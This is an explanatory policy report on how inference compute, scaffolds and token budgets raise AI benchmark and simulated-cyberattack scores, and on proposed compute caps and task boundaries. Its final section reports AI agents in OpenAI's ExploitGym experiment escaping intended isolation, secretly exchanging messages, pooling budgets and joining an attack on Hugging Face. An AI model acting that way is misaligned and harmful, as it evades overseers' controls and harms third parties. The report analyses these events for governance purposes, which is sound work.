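GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a scaffold can improve a model's performance without extra spending. The benchmark consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses (benchmark designers' term for scaffolds). In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to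 preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to compress long conversations.

Astra's best score in the Standard harness was 62.7%, at a cost of $26,098 for the whole benchmark. Its best score in the Provider Adapter was 99.9%, for $18,817, but that run used a different reasoning setting, "high". At "high" in the Standard harness, Astra scored 54.8% for $40,705, so switching to the Provider Adapter at that setting added 45 points and cut the cost by more than half.

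A $25,000 limit on the whole benchmark would have stopped all six of Astra's runs in the Standard harness but none of its six in the Provider Adapter. The worst Provider Adapter run scored 96.7% with reasoning switched off. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this was still 34 points higher than the score with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

These runs don't give a sensible rate of improvement per tenfold increase in cost, because the cheaper ones often did better. Within the Standard harness, raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum lifted the score from 38.6% to 62.7% and lowered the cost from $48,090 to $26,098, probably because a model that reasons more about each move works out the rules sooner and needs fewer moves. On other benchmarks, a model's score typically levels off as its thinking time increases, according to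 ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, according to TNW, and Astra scored 62.7%, so the newer model scored about 55 points higher. News reports often compare Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. Sol's harness had held it back too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the company's own finding that Sol's score tripled once it could keep its reasoning and compress its conversations.

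### Two systems built on top of other models

Johan Land, an independent researcher, built a system for ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the puzzles that o3 attempted. For each test grid, it collects up to 29 candidate answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models produce these by reading the puzzle as text, viewing it as a picture, or writing a program. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the reasoning and choose two answers, since the benchmark allows two guesses. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that the system scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle when ARC Prize ran it on unpublished puzzles. GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle.

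That is 20 points for about 20 times the money, or 15 points per tenfold increase in cost. The real rate may be higher. In Land's own run on the public puzzles, 84% of the requests to GPT-5.2 failed because of rate limits, timeouts and server errors. He suspects that retries inflated the cost of the official run even more, and considers his own run's cost of $19.69 per puzzle more representative. At that cost, the rate would be nearly 20 points per tenfold increase.

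Either way, the rate reflects both compute and scaffold. Land's logs from the public puzzles make it possible to partly separate the two. His system solved 128 of 167 test grids. A majority vote over the same candidates would have solved 120, or 72%, so the judges added eight grids for 13% of the total cost. Most of the advantage over GPT-5.2 alone therefore seems to come from the pool of candidates. But the pool is larger and more diverse than one model would produce, and Land never tested different numbers of candidates because a full run costs about $2,400. He ran the final system once on each set of puzzles.

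On the same leaderboard, the returns to spending more were uneven. Moving GPT-5.2 up one reasoning setting raised its score from 43.3% to 52.9% and its cost per puzzle from $1.39 to $1.90, a rate of 71 points per tenfold increase in cost. GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI's premium version, scored 54.2% at $15.72 per puzzle, only 1.3 points more for eight times the price. Land's system then scored nearly 19 points higher than Pro at two and a half times Pro's price. He expected newer models to close much of that gap cheaply, and wrote that some had already started to.

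Google's AI co-mathematician is a team of agents that search the literature, write code, attempt proofs and review each other's work. It solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which consists of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. Its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19%. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Epoch AI entered the problems and collected the answers itself, and that the system had 48 hours per problem with no limit on tokens or calls. Epoch AI normally tests models in its own harness with a firm limit on tokens.

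The 29 points can't be expressed as a gain per unit of running cost, because Google's researchers say only that their system probably cost more to run than earlier ones. They compare the work in one attempt to a long session of programming with an AI assistant. Some of the agents can also call Gemini Deep Think, a separate reasoning system, so the comparison isn't strictly between the base model and the same model with more compute.

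An example from Google's internal tests suggests that the tools mattered. On a question about geometric tilings, the co-mathematician turned the core of the problem into a logic puzzle and gave it to an existing solver. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think both tried to settle the question by theory alone, which was much harder. The co-mathematician could also waste compute. According to *AI co-mathematician*, the system's agents sometimes got stuck in endless rounds of revision and rejection, and the reasoning got worse as the rounds went on.

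### Simulated cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has some of the best evidence on token budgets, because it records how far an agent has got at each point in a run. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. The tenfold increase in tokens added about six steps, or 19% of the attack.

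Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens and completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reports that it was still improving when it reached the token limit, so its maximum performance is unknown. AISI reports that a later checkpoint, with new weights but the same name, completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Any real improvement came from the new weights, but with only ten attempts each, the difference could easily be luck.

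Newer models have gained more from larger budgets than older ones did. According to The Decoder, AISI's curves for this test show GPT-4o's progress levelling off early, while the newest models climb steeply after the first million tokens. The effects of model and budget therefore can't simply be added together. At 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. This gain from eighteen months of new models was slightly larger than the gain from a tenfold increase in Opus 4.6's budget.

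AISI worked on shorter hacking exercises with Irregular, a company that also tests models' cyber abilities. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, a gain of about 11 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Each doubling of the tokens raised success rates by about as much as the previous one. Runs with the 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average and never more than $60.

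AISI also looked at the average cost of a success, including the cost of failed attempts. On hard tasks, this cost fell at first as the budget grew, because very short runs almost never succeed. Past a certain point it rose again, because the extra tokens went to runs that had already gone wrong. An attacker who cares about money would stop near the point where the cost is lowest, so a cap set well above that point would mostly prevent spending the attacker had little reason to do.

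### Compute, scaffold or model?

| Case | Measured by | Baseline | Comparison run | What else changed | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, ARC-AGI-1 | ARC Prize | $26 per puzzle: 75.7% | $4,560 per puzzle: 87.5% | Nothing known | 5.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Erdős | Adamczewski and Bloom | $300 per problem: 2 of 68 | Over $220,000 in all: 5 of 68 | Agent set-up, attempts per problem | About 4 |
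| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize | $26,098 in all: 62.7% | $18,817 in all: 99.9% | Harness, reasoning setting | None (cheaper run did better) |
| GPT-5.2, ARC-AGI-2 | ARC Prize, in Land | $1.39 per puzzle: 43.3% | $1.90 per puzzle: 52.9% | Nothing known | 71, over a tiny range |
| Land's system against GPT-5.2, ARC-AGI-2 | ARC Prize, in Land | $1.90 per puzzle: 52.9% | $38.99 per puzzle: 72.9% | Scaffold, two more models | 15 |
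| AI co-mathematician against Gemini 3.1 Pro, FrontierMath Tier 4 | Epoch AI, in *AI co-mathematician* | Token limit: 19% | 48 hours, no token limit: 48% | Scaffold, Deep Think | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.6, The Last Ones | AISI | 10 million tokens: 9.8 of 32 steps | 100 million tokens: 16 steps | Nothing known | 19 |
| Several models, short cyber tasks | AISI | 10 million tokens per attempt | 50 million tokens: 8% more tasks solved | Nothing known | 11 |

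When only the budget changed, the gain depended a lot on how well the model did at the lower budget. The o3 preview already solved three-quarters of its puzzles there, so it had little room to improve. Opus 4.6 had more room, since it got less than a third of the way through the attack. On the Erdős conjectures, extra money helped with the three that Astra could just about solve and had no visible effect on the 63 it could not. A cap would therefore limit a model most on tasks at the edge of its ability, and those tasks change with each release.

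The largest gains in the table that don't depend on a bigger budget come from the ARC-AGI-3 harness. This case may be unusual, because the Standard harness deliberately leaves out features that an ordinary OpenAI customer can turn on. It is a poor guide to how much better scaffolding helps an agent that already has good tools. The gain from Land's judges, eight grids out of 167, may be more typical.

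Small samples make all the rates uncertain. With 100 puzzles, chance can easily move a score by four points. A single Erdős conjecture changes the rate by 1.5 points, and The Last Ones is only one task. Dollars and token counts are also only rough measures of compute. Epoch AI and ARC Prize ran the main tests themselves but calculated the costs from companies' list prices, and no company has published the FLOP used for any of these results.

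Nearly every task in the table also has an answer that a program can check. AISI has tested a somewhat wider range. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with token budgets 10 to 1,000 times larger than usual and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. Larger budgets helped substantially on FrontierMath, on tasks in a computer terminal and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. Gains were weaker on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software repair, and on HealthBench, where a grader awards partial credit for medical advice.

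In half of those runs, the software gave the model feedback on whether each submission was correct. This feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. A model working on a new question with no answer key would not get it, so these runs overstate how well the model would do. The results may be about right for hacking, where success is easy to check.

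## Which caps on inference compute have been proposed?

Most published numerical caps on inference compute come from plans to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at all intellectual work. These caps are meant for enormous systems, and an agent that works on one problem for days stays far below every one of them. None sets a numerical limit on compute per task.

### Aguirre's two caps

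Anthony Aguirre makes the most detailed proposal in "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. He wants every jurisdiction that hosts AI systems to impose two hard limits: 10^27 FLOP on all the computation that goes into any output of a model, and 10^20 FLOP/s on the computation used to produce outputs. Both are starting values that governments could adjust. When he chose 10^27 FLOP, it was more than anyone had used to train a model.

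The first cap, proposed in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, limits the total computation behind any one output to 10^27 FLOP. The total includes every computation that could have changed the output, including the training of every model involved. If a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, that leaves 6 × 10^26 FLOP for running it to produce any one output. A model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP could not legally produce anything. The cap counts a FLOP of inference the same as a FLOP of training, although the amount of inference compute needed to substitute for a given amount of training compute varies widely from task to task.

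Aguirre is inconsistent about what the 10^27 limit covers. The chapter applies it to "any AI model output", but the example implementation and the table of risk tiers in the appendixes apply it only to training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of eight proposals for international AI agreements, also lists it as a training limit. If he means it to cover only training, the plan limits the speed of inference but not the total inference used to produce an output.

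Anyone who trains or runs a model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Aguirre) would have to report their compute use to a regulator, even if they stay below the caps. At first they would submit good-faith estimates every quarter. Later, each output would carry cryptographic proof of its total compute and speed.

He also proposes strict liability for AI systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, so their makers and operators would pay for harm even if they had done nothing wrong. A developer could avoid this by showing that its system stays below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, which means at most 10^26 FLOP of training and 10^19 FLOP/s of inference. Some companies might therefore keep their systems well below the legal maximum.

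The appendixes give an example of how governments could phase in enforcement. First, the American government asks companies to stop any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. Within about a year, it requires them to register runs above 10^25 FLOP and requires chip makers to add controls to their hardware. A cluster that can perform 10^18 FLOP/s then needs regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. Next, the United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips create an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency and its members agree on limits, which become law in the member countries. The agency can lower the limits if algorithms improve, or raise them if developers can show that larger systems are safe.

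### Why Aguirre chose compute

Aguirre most wants to prevent a runaway process in which AI development produces a superintelligence that nobody can control. He thinks a ban on that needs as precise a definition as possible, and compute is easier to define and count than capability. Compute also depends on scarce hardware. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Governments could therefore check compliance with the help of a few large firms and leave most computer users alone.

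He doesn't expect the caps to prevent lesser disasters. He writes that a compute limit probably won't prevent artificial general intelligence powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low. He relies on liability, licences and safety standards to address those risks. Those rules would also have to deal with a criminal who uses an ordinary AI agent to break into a hospital.

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre admits several drawbacks. As chips get faster, the rules will apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and perhaps even single chips. Better algorithms may require lower limits or make compute largely irrelevant. He cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI systems improved that quickly, he says, a compute limit wouldn't stay useful for long.

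He also expects complaints about privacy and surveillance. He answers that regulators could receive only usage figures, with no access to the models or to anyone's data, and that the public could inspect the reporting software. He concedes that, at the national level, the plan looks a lot like nationalising computation, but he considers that much safer than governments merging with AI companies and nationalising the most powerful AI itself.

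### What the caps would allow

Aguirre's rate cap equals the combined peak speed of about 101,000 H100s. A system running at the cap would use up the total allowance for an output in

10^27 FLOP / 10^20 FLOP/s = 10^7 seconds,

or about 116 days. It would take less time than that if the model's training had already used part of the allowance.

A billion-token run by a model with 10^11 active parameters takes 2 × 10^20 FLOP. That is two seconds of compute at the rate cap and one five-millionth of the total cap. The run couldn't actually finish in two seconds, because an agent has to generate many of its tokens one after another. Spread over 72 hours, the time limit in FrontierMath Erdős, it would average about 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is less than the peak of one H100. About 130,000 of these agents could run at the same time before their combined compute reached the rate cap.

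The total cap is even harder to reach. To use 10^27 FLOP on inference with this model, an operator would have to process 5 × 10^15 tokens, which would cost $50 billion at the assumed price of $10 per million. By comparison, Epoch AI spent a little over $220,000 on all of GPT-6 Astra's attempts at the Erdős conjectures.

Whether the rate cap would affect a popular AI service depends on what regulators count as one system. Aguirre's chapter applies the cap to a system of connected networks and other software. Under that definition, 130,000 agents coordinating on one project would count together, but presumably not if they worked for unrelated customers. But according to the appendixes, the speed of a network in steady use is roughly the total speed of the cluster that runs it. By that measure, a company with one big cluster could reach the cap just by translating documents and fixing bugs for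 millions of people.

### Limiting speed or limiting the total

A rate cap slows a job but doesn't limit the total compute it can use. The o3 preview's larger run on ARC-AGI-1 used 172 times as much compute as its smaller run and took 13.8 minutes per puzzle. If a rate cap had held it to the smaller run's average speed, it would have taken about 3.7 hours per puzzle but presumably still scored 87.5%. A per-task cap set at the smaller run's compute would have kept the score at 75.7%, no matter how long the operator was willing to wait.

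The same is true of an agent. At 10^16 FLOP/s, roughly the peak speed of ten H100s, the billion-token run takes five and a half hours, and a run a hundred times longer takes 23 days. A per-task cap of 10^20 FLOP would stop both runs after half a billion tokens.

A rate cap is therefore a poor defence against someone who can wait, such as a hacker with one target. It is more useful when speed itself is the danger. If AI systems were designing their own successors, for example, it would give people more time to notice a problem and intervene. A rate cap is also easier to check, since the number and type of chips in a building set a maximum speed, and an inspector wouldn't need to know which tokens belonged to which job.

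### *A Narrow Path*

*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, is a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. It starts with national laws and institutions, adds international bodies to stop rival countries from breaking the rules, and ends with research into powerful AI that stays under human control. Aguirre endorses the plan but thinks it would take more political will than his own plan, because it would put all frontier AI development under a single international organisation.

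According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the plan would prohibit anything above 10^27 FLOP of training or 10^19 FLOP/s, and would require a licence from 10^25 FLOP of training or 10^17 FLOP/s. Both speed thresholds are a tenth of Aguirre's. At peak speed, about 10,000 H100s would reach the prohibition threshold and about 100 would reach the licensing threshold.

At 10^19 FLOP/s, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than three years, and a developer who wanted to finish in four months could use only about 10^26 FLOP. The speed limit works as a second, tighter limit on training, and this may be its main purpose. The announcement of the plan describes its first phase as preventing the development of AI that people can't control, and does not mention rationing the use of existing models. The survey's table lists the FLOP/s figures under processing speed without specifying whether they apply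 to a data centre, a running AI system or both. Even if they apply to inference, the billion-token run would use only 20 seconds of the permitted capacity.

The plan also includes a rule against AIs improving other AIs, which could restrict one use of a trained model regardless of how much compute that use takes. In the discussion under the announcement, one reader called the rule either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. An author replied that it covers only "found systems", meaning systems that a computer finds through mathematical optimisation, so it doesn't affect most ordinary software. The reader answered that nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT, fits that description because an optimisation method produces its weights. That objection seems right if one judges the rule by the AI systems it would cover rather than by its share of all software.

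Another reader pointed out that monitoring large data centres doesn't stop researchers from finding better algorithms, which let smaller computers do the same work. This problem applies to every plan of this kind.

### A draft treaty that leaves inference alone

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and most want to prevent human extinction. Their treaty would prohibit training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's figure, or giving an existing model more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be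 in a monitored facility.

People could keep running existing models, including the 50 to 100 that developers had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using these models because many will have public weights.

The treaty mentions limits on FLOP/s but doesn't set a number. Article VII lets the treaty's technical body restrict the speed of chips and the connections between them, so that inspectors can distinguish permitted inference from training and other prohibited work. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than inference does, so a data centre with slow connections can run models but can't train large ones.

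The limit on further training does restrict inference used for reinforcement learning, which the treaty counts as training. If both generating attempts and learning from them count toward the limit, they use about 8 FLOP per active parameter per token. A developer could then train an existing model with 10^11 active parameters on about 125 billion tokens of its own output before reaching 10^23 FLOP. The limit doesn't apply to tokens the same model generates for customers.

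Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research that makes AI more capable, which their commentary says includes research on better inference algorithms. A company might therefore be allowed to run a model for a year but not to research how to use that time more efficiently. The treaty's definitions are narrower. They don't count prompting, or other methods that leave the weights unchanged, as methods used to create frontier models. It is unclear how the treaty would treat research on scaffolds.

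The treaty doesn't restrict inference, partly because inspectors can more easily verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an old one for dangerous work. The decision also reflects a judgement, made in August 2025, that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. A government that adopted the treaty later would have to make that judgement again for newer models. Scher and colleagues write that governments would have to control inference too if running a model could cause a catastrophe or automate a large part of AI development. They expect such controls to be more invasive.

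They discuss the objection that their plan depends too heavily on large training runs, and cite the inference scaling that began with OpenAI's o-series as an early sign that this dependence may be weakening. They reply that the treaty would probably be sufficient if countries adopted it soon, but that delay could make it inadequate. Another objection is that a country could break the treaty quickly because AI chips would still exist. They answer that good verification and the will to enforce the treaty should be enough. They also accept that governments could abuse the monitoring, but see a greater risk of authoritarian rule if a few people control the first superintelligence.

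The threshold of 16 H100s allows substantial agent runs outside monitored facilities. At peak speed, 16 H100s could do the arithmetic for the billion-token run in three and a half hours, or in about three days at 5% utilisation. The threshold would also be hard to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that investigators can detect most sites with about 10,000 H100s if nobody tries to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult.

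### Which limits would affect today's agents?

| Proposal | Limit on total compute | Limit on speed | Reporting, licensing or monitoring starts at | Effect on running existing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP behind an output, or for training alone | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | Restricts only enormous systems |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP of training | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s | Depends on whether the speed limit covers inference |
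| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP of training, 10^23 of further training | No number | 10^22 FLOP of training or 16 H100s | Monitoring, but no limit on amount |

Today's agents would be affected mainly by the lower thresholds, which apply to the companies and data centres that run them. A provider with 1,000 H100s would have to report its compute under Aguirre's plan and let inspectors in under the draft treaty. It might also need a licence under *A Narrow Path*. None of these rules would stop a customer from using another billion tokens on a problem. The prohibitions on speed would affect only systems that use the equivalent of 10,000 or 100,000 H100s at full speed.

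Some plans to slow AI development would make more compute available for inference. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that companies use less compute to develop frontier models, and suggests that they could earn money by using the rest to serve existing models.

None of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey has a numerical threshold for compute per task. Only four have any compute threshold. Three are in the table, and the fourth, from Al Ramiah and colleagues, would limit training to 10^25 FLOP. The survey covers only international agreements with detailed enforcement or verification measures, so it could have missed a per-task threshold in a national bill or a company's policy. Aguirre's limit on the compute that goes into an output comes closest to a per-task cap, though it is unclear whether it applies to inference.

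Aguirre's cap would have to be far lower to affect the cyberattacks that AISI simulated. Claude Opus 4.6 completed about six more steps of The Last Ones, one of those simulations, with 100 million tokens than with 10 million. Anthropic doesn't publish the model's size, but if it has 10^11 active parameters, the longer run would take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. A cap would have to be below that to prevent the gain, and so at least 50 million times lower than Aguirre's. Such a cap would also stop someone from using a billion tokens to translate a hospital's archive, which takes ten times as much compute, unless each document counted as a separate task.

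## What counts as one task, and which computation belongs to it?

A hospital that has an archive of ten thousand documents translated could count the work as one task or as one task per document. The second option allows ten thousand times as much compute under the same cap. The obvious boundaries for a task are one request, one session, one agent run with its sub-agents, one customer's project, or everything that contributed to an output. These boundaries give very different compute totals, even if everyone involved is honest.

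### One job, several totals

Suppose a company wants to replace all the date-handling code in its booking software. On Monday, a programmer opens a session with a coding agent and asks how the software handles dates. The agent makes 10 calls to the model to answer. The programmer then asks it to replace the code. The agent makes 30 more calls and starts 20 sub-agents, which are separate runs of the same model, each with its own transcript and its own part of the program to work on. Before it stops, the agent saves 5,000 tokens of notes. On Tuesday, a colleague opens a new session, and the agent reads the notes and finishes the job in 20 calls.

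The main transcript grows by 5,000 tokens per call, so it reaches 200,000 tokens on Monday, and the new transcript reaches 100,000 on Tuesday. Each sub-agent starts from the same 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, makes 20 calls, and ends with a transcript of 100,000 tokens. The model has 10^11 active parameters and took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, like the one in the first section. The company's project key, which the provider uses to identify whom to bill, also covers an unrelated program that summarises customers' emails and processes 40 million tokens over the two days.

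| Boundary | What it includes | Counting every token sent | Counting each token once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | The main agent's 30 calls to replace the code | 7.7 × 10^17 FLOP | 3 × 10^16 FLOP |
| One session | The main agent's 40 calls on Monday | 8.2 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^16 |
| One agent run, Monday only | Monday's session and the 20 sub-agents | 5.8 × 10^18 | 3.6 × 10^17 |
| One agent run, both days | The same, plus Tuesday's session | 6.0 × 10^18 | 3.8 × 10^17 |
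| One project | Both days and the email program | 1.4 × 10^19 | 8.4 × 10^18 |
| Everything behind the output | Both days and the model's training | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |

Even excluding the training and the email program, the highest total for this job is 200 times the lowest. Sub-agents and cached text account for most of that difference.

### Requests and sessions

In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) studied about 4,300 sessions in which they and other developers used the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI). They define a request as everything from a user's instruction to the agent's final answer. A request took 8.8 model calls on average. A session is the whole conversation, in which each request builds on the ones before.

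A cap should not treat each request as a separate task, because agents stop to ask questions and each answer from the user starts a new request. An agent that asked five questions during a job would get six times the compute allowance of one that guessed and carried on. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

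Half of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected cost $0.61 or less, but one in a hundred cost at least $178. One in a hundred also stayed open for more than eight days, and the agent spent most of that time waiting for a person. According to the project's website, SyFI's *TraceLab*, a session often covers several problems. A cap per session would therefore count unrelated work as one task if someone left a window open all week, and it would count the booking job as two tasks because a colleague took over on Tuesday.

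Whether a provider can see a whole session depends on who built the scaffold. Anthropic can follow a whole Claude Code session because Claude Code is its own product. Other customers write their own scaffolds and send calls through Anthropic's programming interface (API). Anthropic says it has no reliable way to tell which of those calls belong together.

### Sub-agents and projects

If each token counts once, the sub-agents do nearly nine-tenths of Monday's computation, so leaving them out would miss most of it. Splitting work into parts and checking each part is also one of the main ways agents gain capability from compute. An agent's run, including its sub-agents, is therefore the unit closest to what a per-task cap is meant to limit.

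It is also harder for a provider to see. Unless the scaffold labels its calls, 20 sub-agents look like 20 separate conversations under the same key. They could come from one programmer's job or from 20 programmers working on the same software.

A provider can easily add up a project's compute because every call includes a key. But the total depends as much on how a company organises its accounts as on the size of any job. In the example, the email program accounts for 95% of the project's total when each token counts once. If another company created a separate key for every program, its date replacement would appear as a small project.

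### Cached text and saved notes

Of the 54.9 billion input tokens in the data from Zhu and colleagues, 52.6 billion came from the provider's cache. Counting all input and output tokens gives a total about 22 times as high as counting only the output and the uncached input.

Counting only the work the chips did seems fairer, but the count then depends on how long the user takes to reply, because providers delete cached text after a while. *TokTier* (2026) calculates from the same data that the cache supplied an average of 96% of a call's input if less than a minute had passed since the previous call, and 17% if more than an hour had. If Monday's programmer took more than an hour for lunch before asking one last question, the provider would, at that average, have to process about 166,000 of the transcript's 200,000 tokens again. This would nearly double the session's compute.

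This effect is large in practice. Zhu and colleagues found that lost cache entries caused 3.8 times as much input processing as new text did. A regulator could avoid the problem by counting each token once per transcript, even if the provider had to process it again. The count would then measure the job rather than the data centre's workload, so it would no longer match the FLOP the chips performed.

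The sub-agents share 20,000 tokens of opening text, which the provider, with good caching, processes once for all 20 of them. If the whole run is one task, there is no need to divide that computation among them. But if each sub-agent were a separate task, someone would have to decide whether to assign the computation to the first one, divide it by 20, or count it in full for each.

Saved notes cause the opposite error, because they make a large amount of earlier computation look small. Reading the 5,000 tokens of notes takes 10^15 FLOP, but the work behind them took 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP on Monday. A count that starts with Tuesday's session puts the whole job at 2 × 10^16 FLOP. The scaffold could fix this by saving a running total with the notes, so that the count for the colleague's session starts from Monday's figure.

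That total would never go down, though. An agent that maintains the same software for years reads notes from earlier runs every time it starts, so it would eventually reach any cap through routine work. Carrying the count forward makes sense only with a rule for when a task is finished.

### Aguirre's compute causal graph

Anthony Aguirre starts from an output and works backwards, counting every computation that could have changed it, including the training of every model involved. The appendixes to Keep the Future Human call these computations the output's "compute causal graph" and their total its "output compute". An earlier computation counts even if it is unclear whether it had any influence. If an input came from another AI model, the computation behind that input counts too, and so on back.

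This definition handles several of the difficulties in the booking job well. It includes the sub-agents whether or not anyone labelled them, and it connects Tuesday's work to Monday's through the notes. It excludes the email program because that program had no influence on the date code. But it also includes the test suite and the compiler. If a different AI model wrote part of the old booking software, that model's training counts too.

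Most of the total comes from training. The model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about 16 million times the 3.8 × 10^17 FLOP of inference over the two days. If the job were a thousand times larger, its output compute would rise by less than 0.01%. A limit on output compute would therefore allow both a small repair and a huge agent run with the same model, or block both, unless the limit were only just above the model's training compute. A regulator also can't add up the output compute of different jobs, because that would count the same training run more than once.

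The tracing stops wherever a person has made "a significant change to the input", but the definition has no criterion for significance. If the colleague edits the agent's notes before Tuesday's session, rewriting them from scratch is presumably significant and correcting a typo is not. People could reasonably disagree about an edit that reorders the plan and deletes a third of it.

If the agent used the same model on both days, it hardly matters whether the edit is significant, because Tuesday's total already includes the model's training. But suppose Monday's agent used a larger model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If the edit is insignificant, the finished code has an output compute of about 5.06 × 10^26 FLOP. If it is significant, the larger model's compute is not counted and the total is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than an eightieth as much. Measuring compute can't settle whether the edit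 is significant, because that depends on how much a person contributed.

Another of Aguirre's rules also depends on human judgement. If a developer trains several models and a person decides which one to keep, the discarded ones don't count. The same rule would produce odd results for inference, because the count would depend on whether a person or a test suite chose among the attempts, even though the company gets much the same benefit from the extra attempts either way. If a programmer had the agent write 20 versions of the date code and picked the best, only one would count. If a test suite picked the version, all 20 would count, because a different result in any of them could have changed the choice.

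Aguirre's other measure, the "inference compute rate", avoids the problem with training. It is the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs:

rate = (output compute after − output compute before) / time between outputs.

Both totals include the model's training compute, so it cancels out. If Monday's work takes an hour and the finished code is the output, the rate is 3.6 × 10^17 / 3,600, or 10^14 FLOP/s, about a tenth of an H100's peak speed. If each token is an output, a single transcript written at 50 tokens per second has a rate of 10^13 FLOP/s. To calculate the rate, someone has to decide what counts as an output, but not where the task's boundaries are.

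### Were 1,200 agents working on one task?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had its own exercise and budget, and OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

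OpenAI had set separate exercises and was not trying to divide up a large job. A count by request or session would have recorded one task for each agent. A count that followed only sub-agents would have given the same result, because the agents on the message board weren't one another's sub-agents. A count by project could have treated the whole experiment as one task, including the many thousands of agents that never found the board.

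The budgets of individual agents are a poor guide to what the group could do. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that one agent, as its budget ran down, passed its work to another agent that had the same exercise and far more budget left. The recipient then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents from the board at random, 9 had received work that could be traced back to the recipient. Some agents with little budget left ran experiments that risked failing their own exercises but gave others useful information, so compute counted toward one exercise was used for another.

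Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. If a cap is meant to limit capability, that is a good reason to treat the joint work as one task from when the agents began relying on each other's results. It would still be hard to decide how much compute to include, because the agents pursued several joint projects, some continued with their own exercises, and some read the messages without posting. Nobody could have drawn this boundary when OpenAI started the experiment, because the group didn't exist yet.

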